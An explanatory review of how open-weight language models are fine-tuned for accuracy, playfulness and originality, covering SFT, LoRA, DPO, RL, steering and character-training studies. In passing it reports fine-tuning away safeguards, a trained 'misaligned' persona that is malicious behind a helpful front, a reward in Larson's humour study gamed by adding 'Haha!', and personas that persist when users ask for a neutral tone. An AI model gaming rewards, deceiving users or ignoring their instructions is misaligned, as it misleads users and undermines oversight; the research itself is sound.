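# Fine-tuning open-weight language models for accuracy or playfulness, and what it means for alignment

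## How a released model's behaviour is changed, and how the change is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices and set by training, to compute a probability for every possible next token. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. People fine-tune open-weight models to make them more accurate in some field, to give them a joking or friendly manner, to improve their fiction, and sometimes to stop them refusing harmful requests. All of these goals are pursued by applying the same few techniques to the same weights, so a change aimed at one can disturb another.

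### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

In the first phase, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later phases, shows how two models completed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar facts, much like a badly scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote two sentences, one naming Bush and one giving his dates in office.

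Post-training covers the steps between those two kinds of model. Developers first show the model example conversations, then train it on people's preferences between answers and, increasingly, reward it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Post-training can make a model much more useful. In an early demonstration, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that evaluators preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Post-training can also take much less compute than pretraining. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on top of 2.8 million for the base model.

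Lambert argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. He cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers changed only the post-training. He says this probably holds for light post-training that specializes a model, and less well for the heavy reinforcement learning behind the newest systems. Outsiders usually fine-tune lightly, so there is some reason to expect them to change a model's manner more easily than its knowledge.

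### What a download allows

A company that keeps its weights private lets customers use the model through a website or an API, which lets their software exchange text with the model. The company can filter the text going in and out, keep logs, ban users and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the weights are public, users can switch off any filter outside the model, fine-tune away safeguards inside it, or add abilities. Nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the copies. The paper illustrates the recall problem with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

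Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too. But these companies still choose which training jobs to accept.

Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture from October, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe. Without the data, a person who downloads the weights can still fine-tune the model freely but often cannot find out which training data produced a given habit.

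In late 2026, the main open-weight model families from China are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Those from the United States are Meta's Llama and Muse, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron. DeepSeek's models use the permissive MIT licence, and Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use the similar Apache 2.0 licence, but the licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require large commercial hosts to make a separate agreement.

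The best open-weight models are close to the best private ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on an index that combines many benchmarks. The strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a private model had first reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most published fine-tuning experiments use much smaller and older models, commonly with four to eight billion weights, because a university group can afford to train them many times. Their results may not hold for a model of Kimi's size.

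### Learning from examples: SFT and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss, meaning the number that training tries to make small, is

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to the example's next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections fall where the example surprised the model most. As Lambert notes, this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that the trainer leaves the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to answer and not to imitate users.

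The loss depends only on how closely the model's answer matches the example, so an example with a wrong date teaches that date as readily as if it were correct. A good answer in different words gets no credit. If the example answers are funny, short and slightly careless, training pushes the model towards all three traits.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction beside them. Each chosen weight matrix W becomes

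W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α is a constant that scales the correction. Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096. The formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) then gives 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the number in W. B starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before training. After training, the trainer can add the product BA into W, and the resulting model runs no slower than the original.

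Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the saved file for one adaptation of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on their tasks. Files that small are easy to share and swap. The training objective is chosen separately, so LoRA can be combined with SFT or with either of the two methods below.

### Learning from comparisons: DPO

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on such pairs. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

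L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the same model from before training. The first ratio is how much more probable the preferred answer has become since the start, and the second is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how much a given change in the ratios counts.

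At the start, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, σ(0) is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls only to 0.49 with β at 0.1, a common setting. A small β therefore lets the model move far from its starting point before the loss levels off. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the text could degenerate.

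The DPO loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Some trainers add a small SFT term on the preferred answer to prevent this. If the preferred answer is both funnier and longer than the rejected one, the model may learn to write longer answers when the trainer only wanted funnier ones, because DPO doesn't separate the two differences.

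### Learning from scores: reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a program that checks a result, from another language model with a marking scheme, or from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The usual objective is to maximize

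average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second part is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The penalty is heavy when training makes common a behaviour that the original model almost never showed. In a simplified case, every answer is either joking or plain. If the starting model jokes in half its answers and the trained one jokes in 90%, the divergence is 0.37. If the starting model jokes in only 1% of its answers and the trained one in 90%, the divergence is 3.8, about ten times as much.

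Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a model that drifts too far from its starting point during training. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and without the penalty the model may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, a model optimized too far can repeat itself, suddenly change language, or write fluent mathematics with absurd results. DPO has the same penalty built in, since Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the objective that includes it.

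The choice between SFT and RL affects what other skills the model loses. In one experiment that Lambert reports, Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate city streets by compass directions, then tested it on directions that used "left" and "right". RL raised its per-step accuracy on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the loss of old skills closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96) across several kinds of SFT and RL. Training on the model's own answers protected the old skills, since those answers are already close to what it would write. An SFT dataset written by someone else can differ much more from what the model would write. Both studies concern tasks with right answers, so their findings may not hold for changes of tone.

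### Changing behaviour without changing weights

The easiest alternative to fine-tuning is a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation that the user normally does not see. One line telling the model to talk like a pirate is enough to make it do so. The weights do not change, and the effect ends when someone deletes the line.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer passes on, as the model processes text. To build a steering direction for sycophancy, for instance, a researcher has the model answer the same questions under instructions to flatter and under instructions not to, averages the activations at one layer for each set of answers, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector v to the activations h at every token, so that h becomes h + c·v, strengthens the trait if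 c is positive and weakens it if c is negative. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so it can be done on a downloaded model but not through a normal API. It is also easy to overdo. In the case Lambert describes, a model steered towards "evil" gave slightly less ethical advice at c = 0.5 and enthusiastic, extreme content at c = 2.5.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared fine-tuning with system prompts and steering. They used each method to give three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven personas, including a humorous one. A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture. They then told the models to drop any role-play and checked whether a classifier could still recognize the persona. Models given system prompts often returned to the standard helpful-assistant voice. Steering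 worked well in Llama and Gemma but badly in Qwen. Fine-tuning did best on average. It also produced more coherent answers than steering, winning between 78% and 94% of comparisons depending on the model. It won about 90% of comparisons against system prompts for Llama and Qwen but only 56.5% for Gemma, so a prompt alone may work nearly as well for some models when no one is trying to make them drop the persona.

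### Five different targets

Fine-tuning studies use words like "better" and "more engaging" for several separate things. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. "Canberra" is a correct answer, and "I don't know" is an abstention. "Canberra, so that Sydney and Melbourne could both lose" is correct and playful, while the same joke with Sydney as the answer would be playful and wrong. "Don't worry, lots of people mix this one up. It's Canberra" is warm, meaning that it conveys friendliness and good intent, but it isn't funny. Testing originality requires a different task, such as writing a story or a poem, because originality is about whether the writing differs from what the model, or any model, would usually produce.

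Accuracy is hard to interpret without the abstention rate, because abstaining can lower accuracy over all questions while raising it over the questions attempted. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. After training, it might get 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstain on 35. Its accuracy over all questions fell by 5 percentage points, but its accuracy over the questions it attempted rose from 60% to about 85%, and it made a quarter as many false statements. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. Abstention is different from refusal, where the model declines a request because it is harmful.

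Refusals can also differ in manner while their content stays the same. Maiya and colleagues' sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own style.

### Benchmarks and their blind spots

Four standard tests recur in this research. TriviaQA measures factual recall with short trivia questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests, and researchers count how many a model refuses. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, in 38 categories, on which people often hold false beliefs. A model can fail it by repeating a popular misconception learned from human text. Among the models of 2021, the largest were generally the least truthful.

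A playful model's score on a multiple-choice test can depend on the scoring method. A tester can let the model write an answer and search it for the right option, or can skip the writing and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Lambert warns that the first method can produce very low scores just because answers come in an unexpected format, and a model that opens with a joke may well answer that way. Maiya and colleagues used the second method, which gives the model no chance to joke, for all their capability checks. Their scores therefore measure what the fine-tuned models still know, but not whether a full answer in character is as accurate as a plain one.

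Tone and originality have no answer key, so researchers often ask another language model to act as judge. Such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, longer answers, or answers from their own model family. Even so, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as humans agreed with one another, according to research reviewed in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Newer judges seem less swayed by length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on one set of chat questions, but cautions against extending the result to other marking schemes. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, most judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

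Using several judges helps only with errors they do not share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, against 0.44 for human raters. If judges and people differ this much on something as easy to measure as wordiness, the judges' agreement on what is funny also needs checking against human ratings. Maiya and colleagues' coherence result has a related weakness. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the model answers for their DPO training and acted as the judge, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own. They acknowledge that model-based evaluation can be circular and recommend using human raters and other judges.

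### Four tests of a reliable shift

A fine-tuning method changes behaviour reliably if it meets four conditions, and few studies check them all.

**Results vary between training runs and between evaluations.** Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds can produce noticeably different models, and even a single model's scores vary between evaluations. In figures that Lambert reproduces from the Olmo 3 project, repeated evaluations had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so a one-point gain on GPQA from a single run can't be distinguished from noise. Developers often train several times and keep the best result, which is sensible for a product, but outsiders can learn little from that result about what another run would produce.

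Fine-tuned behaviour should carry over to new topics and hold under pressure. A model trained to joke about cooking should also joke about tax, and should keep doing so when a user pushes back or when the earlier conversation was in a plain voice. Maiya and colleagues tested the last case by letting the original model write the first reply and the fine-tuned model the second. For Qwen, a classifier's score for recognizing the persona was 0.66 out of 1 after DPO alone, and 0.86 after further SFT on texts in which the model described itself and talked to itself in character.

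**Researchers measure the side effects.** If researchers report only the trait they trained, readers can't tell what else got worse. Averages and summaries can also hide losses. In results from Maiya and colleagues, Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with a loving persona, a drop of about 7 percentage points where the standard error is 1.2, although the paper concludes that only a deliberately malicious persona caused notable losses in capability. The same training raised Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, by more than 10 points.

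**Some effects of fine-tuning can be predicted before training.** Researchers can use steering vectors to estimate how the data will change a model. They run the proposed training answers through the untouched model and measure how far these lie from its own answers along the direction for a trait such as sycophancy. This gives an earlier signal than KL divergence, which is linked to forgetting but is known only once training has begun. Lambert reports that the method flags individual examples likely to shift the persona, including some that ordinary content filters miss. It works only for traits for which someone has built a vector.

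## Training a playful persona into a model

Anthropic and OpenAI use character training to shape their assistants' personalities, but neither has published its full method. Maiya and colleagues built an open version and released the code, training data and trained models, which makes their humorous persona the best-documented case of playfulness trained into open-weight models. Their other ten personas are sarcastic, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and devoted to the good of humanity) and misaligned (malicious behind a helpful front). They started with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that already worked as assistants.

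### The constitution

Each persona begins as a constitution, here about ten handwritten sentences in the first person. The researchers revised the wording of their constitutions after testing early models. The humorous constitution covers wit, playful analogies, gentle teasing, jokes about the assistant's own imperfections, and some levity even on serious subjects. It also covers suiting jokes to the context and respecting people's feelings. None of its ten sentences is about being correct, so a model could follow them all and still get facts wrong.

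The paper's one-line description of this persona starts with "a warm assistant", so the training aims for warmth as well as playfulness. Any drop in accuracy would be hard to attribute to playfulness alone, because training for warmth by itself can make a model less accurate.

### DPO on a teacher's answers

For every sentence in the constitution, the researchers wrote five prompts that might bring out the trait, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote 45 more. The humorous set includes "How are you feeling today?" and a request for song lyrics about lost love. They added these prompts, roughly 500 in total, to LIMA, a general collection of questions and requests.

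The teacher, a much larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, answered every prompt with the constitution in its system prompt. These answers became the preferred half of each DPO pair. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers became the rejected half. The researchers left the constitution out of the training pairs, so the small model had to learn to joke without being told to. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 6 million tokens, with β at 0.1, a KL penalty and a small SFT term on the preferred answers.

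Besides its humour, the preferred answer in each pair differs from the rejected one by having GLM's vocabulary, typical length and factual knowledge, and DPO rewards all of these. If the small model had written both answers, once with the constitution and once without, the pairs would have isolated the persona better, though the jokes might have been worse.

### SFT on the model's own reflections

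In the next stage, the model wrote its own training data. The researchers gave it ten prompts about itself, such as requests for a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They also had it hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The system prompt gave both copies complete freedom in half of these conversations and invited them to reflect in the other half. The constitution was in the system prompt while the model wrote, but the researchers removed it before training. They then ran one pass of SFT on all 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens, and merged the resulting LoRA correction with the one from DPO.

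This stage is meant to fill in details that ten sentences leave open. For instance, the nonchalant Llama expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers illustrate the effect on the humorous persona with a haiku. The original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight, and used similar themes when asked again. After DPO, it still wrote about snowflakes and winter. After the second stage, it compared its thoughts to popcorn, some sweet and some sour. The researchers chose this example themselves and call it anecdotal, but it fits their broader finding that DPO alone leaves some of the old habits in place.

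### How firmly the persona holds

To find out which traits a model favours, the researchers offered it two at a time, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. They used GLM to infer the choice from each answer. From 25,000 answers covering about 150 traits, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, the kind of rating used for chess players.

Before training, Qwen tended to give methodical and formal answers, Llama colloquial ones, and Gemma excitable and even anxious ones. The rank correlation between the models' trait lists averaged 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order. After training with the loving constitution, it averaged 0.87. The method therefore moved three different models towards much the same character, which is good evidence that it is reliable. It also weakened opposing traits such as arrogance, although the constitution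 lists only desired behaviour. But the 0.87 applies to the loving persona, and humorous models may converge less.

Character training works better on some newer models than on others. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained four models to make cautious choices. On Gemma-4-31B, the best constitution raised the rate of cautious choices from a very low level to near that of the prompted teacher. On Qwen3.5-9B, no constitution raised the rate much at medium stakes. These results concern decisions rather than tone, but they are a reason to test each new model before relying on the method.

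When a model already shows a trait, it is also hard to tell how much training contributed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which trains constitutions into gpt-oss-20b, addresses this by including rules about cheese and about America. The model has no such preferences before training, so the effect is easy to see. The effect on humour is harder to see, because an assistant without this training also jokes now and then.

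When Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop their personas, the fine-tuned ones were the most likely to keep them. The researchers tested 500 ordinary prompts with eight instructions, ranging from "Respond naturally only" to a request to try very hard to be neutral. Their classifier had no category for a plain assistant, so a faint trace of the persona may sometimes have been enough for a response to count as in persona.

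The researchers count this persistence as a success, but it can also be a fault. If a user asks for a neutral tone and still gets jokes, the model is ignoring instructions. For a product, a better result would be a persona that lasts through a long conversation but stops when the user asks. The eight instructions don't separate useful persistence from failure to follow instructions, because some try to expose role-play while others request a plain style.

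The test in which the fine-tuned model takes over after a plain first answer is closer to ordinary use, since the user just writes "Tell me more". The researchers used an F1 score to measure how well the classifier recognized the persona. A score of 1 means that it found every example and mislabeled none. Llama's score rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after both stages, and Gemma's rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Qwen's also rose but remained the lowest, at 0.86. A judge found the fully trained models' answers more coherent than the DPO-only models' answers in 75% to 88% of comparisons. These figures are averages over all the personas, so the humorous one may have done better or worse.

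### Did the training harm other abilities?

The paper claims that only the misaligned persona lost notable capability. This claim rests on five benchmarks, which the researchers ran on the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas but not on the humorous one. The table gives the scores on three of the benchmarks, in per cent. The standard errors are about 1.2 points for TruthfulQA, 1.3 for WinoGrande and 3.3 for MMLU.

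| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama, WinoGrande | 72.6 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 59.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
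| Gemma, WinoGrande | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The claim holds fairly well for Gemma, whose TruthfulQA score rose slightly under both benign personas, but less well for Qwen and Llama. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by almost the same amount with the loving and flourishing personas. Llama's scores fell slightly on all five benchmarks under both benign personas. Most of these drops are individually within the margin of error, but together they suggest a slight general decline.

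Qwen's WinoGrande score rose by 8 to 11 points under all three personas, including the malicious one. The cause is more likely to be something the three training runs shared, such as GLM's style of answering, than a separate effect of each persona. A shared cause may also explain Qwen's fall on TruthfulQA. If so, the humorous Qwen's score probably fell by a similar amount. Training a deliberately plain persona with the same steps would have shown how much of each change came from the procedure.

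A simpler explanation for the large losses under the misaligned persona is that its constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, so many of the training examples contained subtle errors. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. It reports that fine-tuning on answers from a malicious character left MMLU scores almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered them across subjects. Errors in the examples therefore seem to damage knowledge more than an unpleasant character does. A humorous persona's effect on accuracy may depend largely on whether the example jokes contain false claims, as exaggerated jokes often do.

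A model can also score well on benchmarks while writing badly. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards six personas, one of them humorous. For every persona except one that makes things up, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even when the steering was strong enough that the models' written answers stopped making sense. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can keep its score after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph. These models were steered, not trained, but Maiya and colleagues' benchmarks are also multiple-choice.

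### What prompting and steering cost

Setting a persona with a system prompt may also affect accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models with prompts that told them to act as experts. Every version of the prompt lowered MMLU accuracy, and the shortest lowered it least. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a judge marks out of ten, scores fell by 0.65 for coding and 0.20 for humanities. A comic persona might also interfere with recall, but the study did not test one.

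Steering takes more adjustment than either prompting or training. Maiya and colleagues had to set the steering strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, to get similar effects, whereas their training recipe worked on all three without changes. Some styles are much easier to steer than others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), informal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten most steerable traits in both models tested, while rhyme and the style of a tweet were among the ten least steerable. Steering may therefore be able to produce a chatty manner even when it can't produce a specific comic form.

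Izawa and colleagues traced persona control to three attention heads (small components that carry information between tokens) in a single layer of each model. Steering only those heads produced the persona with much less loss of coherence than less precise steering.

*PERSONA* (2026) reports that its method of combining personality vectors preserved or slightly improved scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA. However, the method sets the steering strength separately for each question, and on MMLU the strengths were near zero. Switching the personality off for exam questions is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can recall facts equally well while joking.

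### A joking manner and actual jokes

A classifier can recognize a humorous persona in text that isn't funny, perhaps from exclamation marks, food metaphors and teasing alone. Maiya and colleagues measured this style, and their method clearly produces it. Researchers who try to make models funnier have had less certain results.

The most encouraging result comes from *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), which fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to write jokes. Two larger models played six comic characters, such as a cynic, an absurdist and a lover of puns, and wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 headlines and word pairs. Llama 3.3 70B compared the jokes in pairs, and the researchers trained the small model on the ten best for each prompt. On 400 new prompts, the same judge ranked the small model third of fifteen models, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b.

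The choice of examples mattered more than the training method. Adding DPO brought no clear improvement over SFT. When Ajayi and Mitra trained the model further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, its rating fell from 1084 to 653, perhaps because such jokes depend on live delivery. Training the model to reason before joking usually lowered its rank, since it then tended to explain the joke.

The judge that picked the training jokes also produced the main ranking, so the model may have learned that judge's taste. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave a similar ranking, but the human evidence was weak. Three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7% of them. The judge matched the human consensus on 58.3%, while random guessing would match 50% if there were no ties. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), by the same two researchers, also found that small specialized models performed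 on par with far larger ones. It relied on automated judges and the same two sets of prompts, so it adds little independent evidence.

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to doubt models as judges of humour. Five leading models played nearly 5,000 rounds of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. The models picked the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% by chance, and agreed with one another in 21% to 45%. Part of that agreement came from shared habits, such as favouring jokes about the body and cards in certain positions. Human taste varies so much that always picking the most popular card matches the player's choice only 19% of the time, so the models were not far below a realistic ceiling. But because the models share preferences that people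 don't, a second AI judge may confirm the first one's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning depends even more on the judge, since the model trains directly on its score. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to be good-humoured during shared office tasks such as sorting a supply closet. The reward included the probability that another model, playing the audience, would begin its next reply with laughter. This probability was easy to inflate. Adding "Haha!" to a reply typically raised it several hundredfold, and laughter from the conversation partner raised it as well. Larson fixed most of this by deleting laughter from both speakers' text before scoring, though "xD" and a few emoji still raised the score. An alternative reward, designed to detect surprise, accepted 13 of 50 randomly shuffled replies and 12 of 50 witty ones.

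After the final training run, the combined score, which includes humour, staying on topic and not repeating oneself, rose from 0.65 to 0.74. Conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110 in 1,000. The humour component rose by only 0.009, short of the target of 0.015 Larson had set in advance, and it missed the target again in two repeat evaluations. The model had become a better conversation partner, but there was no clear evidence that it had become funnier, and no panel of people rated it.

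Small models may have little comic ability for fine-tuning to draw out. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) extracted steering directions for four personas at successive points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. The "evil" direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, a tiny part of pretraining, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end. The researchers suggest that humour needs a grasp of context and implication that the model was still acquiring. They also found that post-training mostly changed the strength of existing personas. If so, a light fine-tune could easily make a small model joke more often, but better jokes would require a more capable model or, as in *HumorGen*, examples from one.

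### Controlling humour and another trait together

A playful and accurate assistant has to meet two demands in the same answer. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle two style traits at once in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*. They prompted Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B to write arguments, stories and descriptions of data at five levels of humour, from none to maximum. GPT-4.1 then ranked the results by how funny they were. A correlation of 1 between the requested and judged order would mean perfect control.

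When the prompt asked only for humour, Llama scored 0.81 for control of humour on stories. When the prompt also set a random level of persuasiveness, that score fell to 0.33, and on descriptions of data it fell from 0.73 to 0.17. The other models' scores on stories fell much less, from 0.95 to 0.74 for Gemma and from 0.92 to 0.88 for Qwen. Control of persuasiveness also fell when humour was the second request, with Qwen's score on arguments dropping from 0.96 to 0.81. The paper's title therefore overstates the problem for the better models, but adding a second trait made control of humour worse in every model and task.

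Labroo and colleagues used only prompts, so training on examples that combine both traits might work better. Their six traits did not include accuracy. The closest was clarity, which they paired with politeness, but prompting failed to control the clarity of Llama's arguments even when clarity was the only trait targeted (a correlation of −0.02). Since two styles can interfere with each other, it is plausible that humour and accuracy can too, but accuracy depends on a model's knowledge as well as its style.

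### Accuracy after training for humour

No published study appears to have measured factual accuracy before and after training a model specifically to be humorous. Maiya and colleagues left the humorous persona out of their benchmarks, Ajayi and Mitra tested how funny the jokes were, and Larson did not test other abilities.

The closest evidence comes from steering. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, steered three open-weight models towards seven traits while they answered ten school questions in science and English. GPT-5.2 marked the answers against the official marking schemes on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering Qwen3-4B towards humour lowered its average mark by 0.42, the largest drop from any trait in that model. In Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many weights, no trait had a statistically significant effect.

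The drop in the small model's marks may have little to do with jokes, because steering it towards seriousness, the opposite of humour, also lowered them substantially. Pushing its activations in either direction seems to have disrupted its answers. The failures across traits included invented evidence and leaked planning notes. Steering harmed answers about interpreting texts far more than answers about science. Averaged over the traits, the small model's marks shifted by 0.26 in English and 0.07 in science. A humorous manner may therefore harm short factual answers less than long interpretive ones.

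Fine-tuning might do less harm than steering, since Maiya and colleagues found that it gives more coherent answers. Researchers could test this by training a humorous persona and a plain one through the same steps, then checking every claim in their full written answers, including those in jokes.

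## Training a model to write with more originality

A model can joke in every answer and still tell much the same story each time. Diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Novelty is how much a single answer differs from a reference set, such as other people's answers, and surprise is how improbable a text is according to some language model. Random words can score highly on all three, so a useful measure of originality must also account for quality.

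### Why post-training makes writing more uniform

People comparing two answers tend to favour the one that is more probable under a base model, even when both are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites this finding by Zhang and colleagues, who call the tendency typicality bias.

Training then magnifies the bias. When a model maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two story openings start out equally probable and the more familiar one gets a reward 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, the familiar opening ends up e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other, a split of roughly 88 to 12. DPO has the same objective, so it tends to have the same effect. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026),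 a survey, attributes the loss of diversity to objectives that concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred answers.

SFT can also narrow a model's writing if the training examples have little variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B that went through the same stages with different data. They had each model answer every prompt 16 times, converted the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and averaged the distances between them. The "Think" version, which was trained on two teacher models' answers, lost 62% of the base model's diversity during SFT, averaged over 15 tasks, and only another 4% during DPO. The "Instruct" version, whose examples came from more sources, lost 38% during SFT and another 23% during DPO. Both finished with little more than a third of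 the original diversity.

SFT doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports experiments in which SFT left a model's output less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and dataset.

### What changes in a story at each stage

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human short stories at four points and had four models write the rest. The models were the successive base, SFT, DPO and RL versions of an OLMo model with 32 billion weights. Most of the stories (3,023) came from *The New Yorker*, with 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing site.

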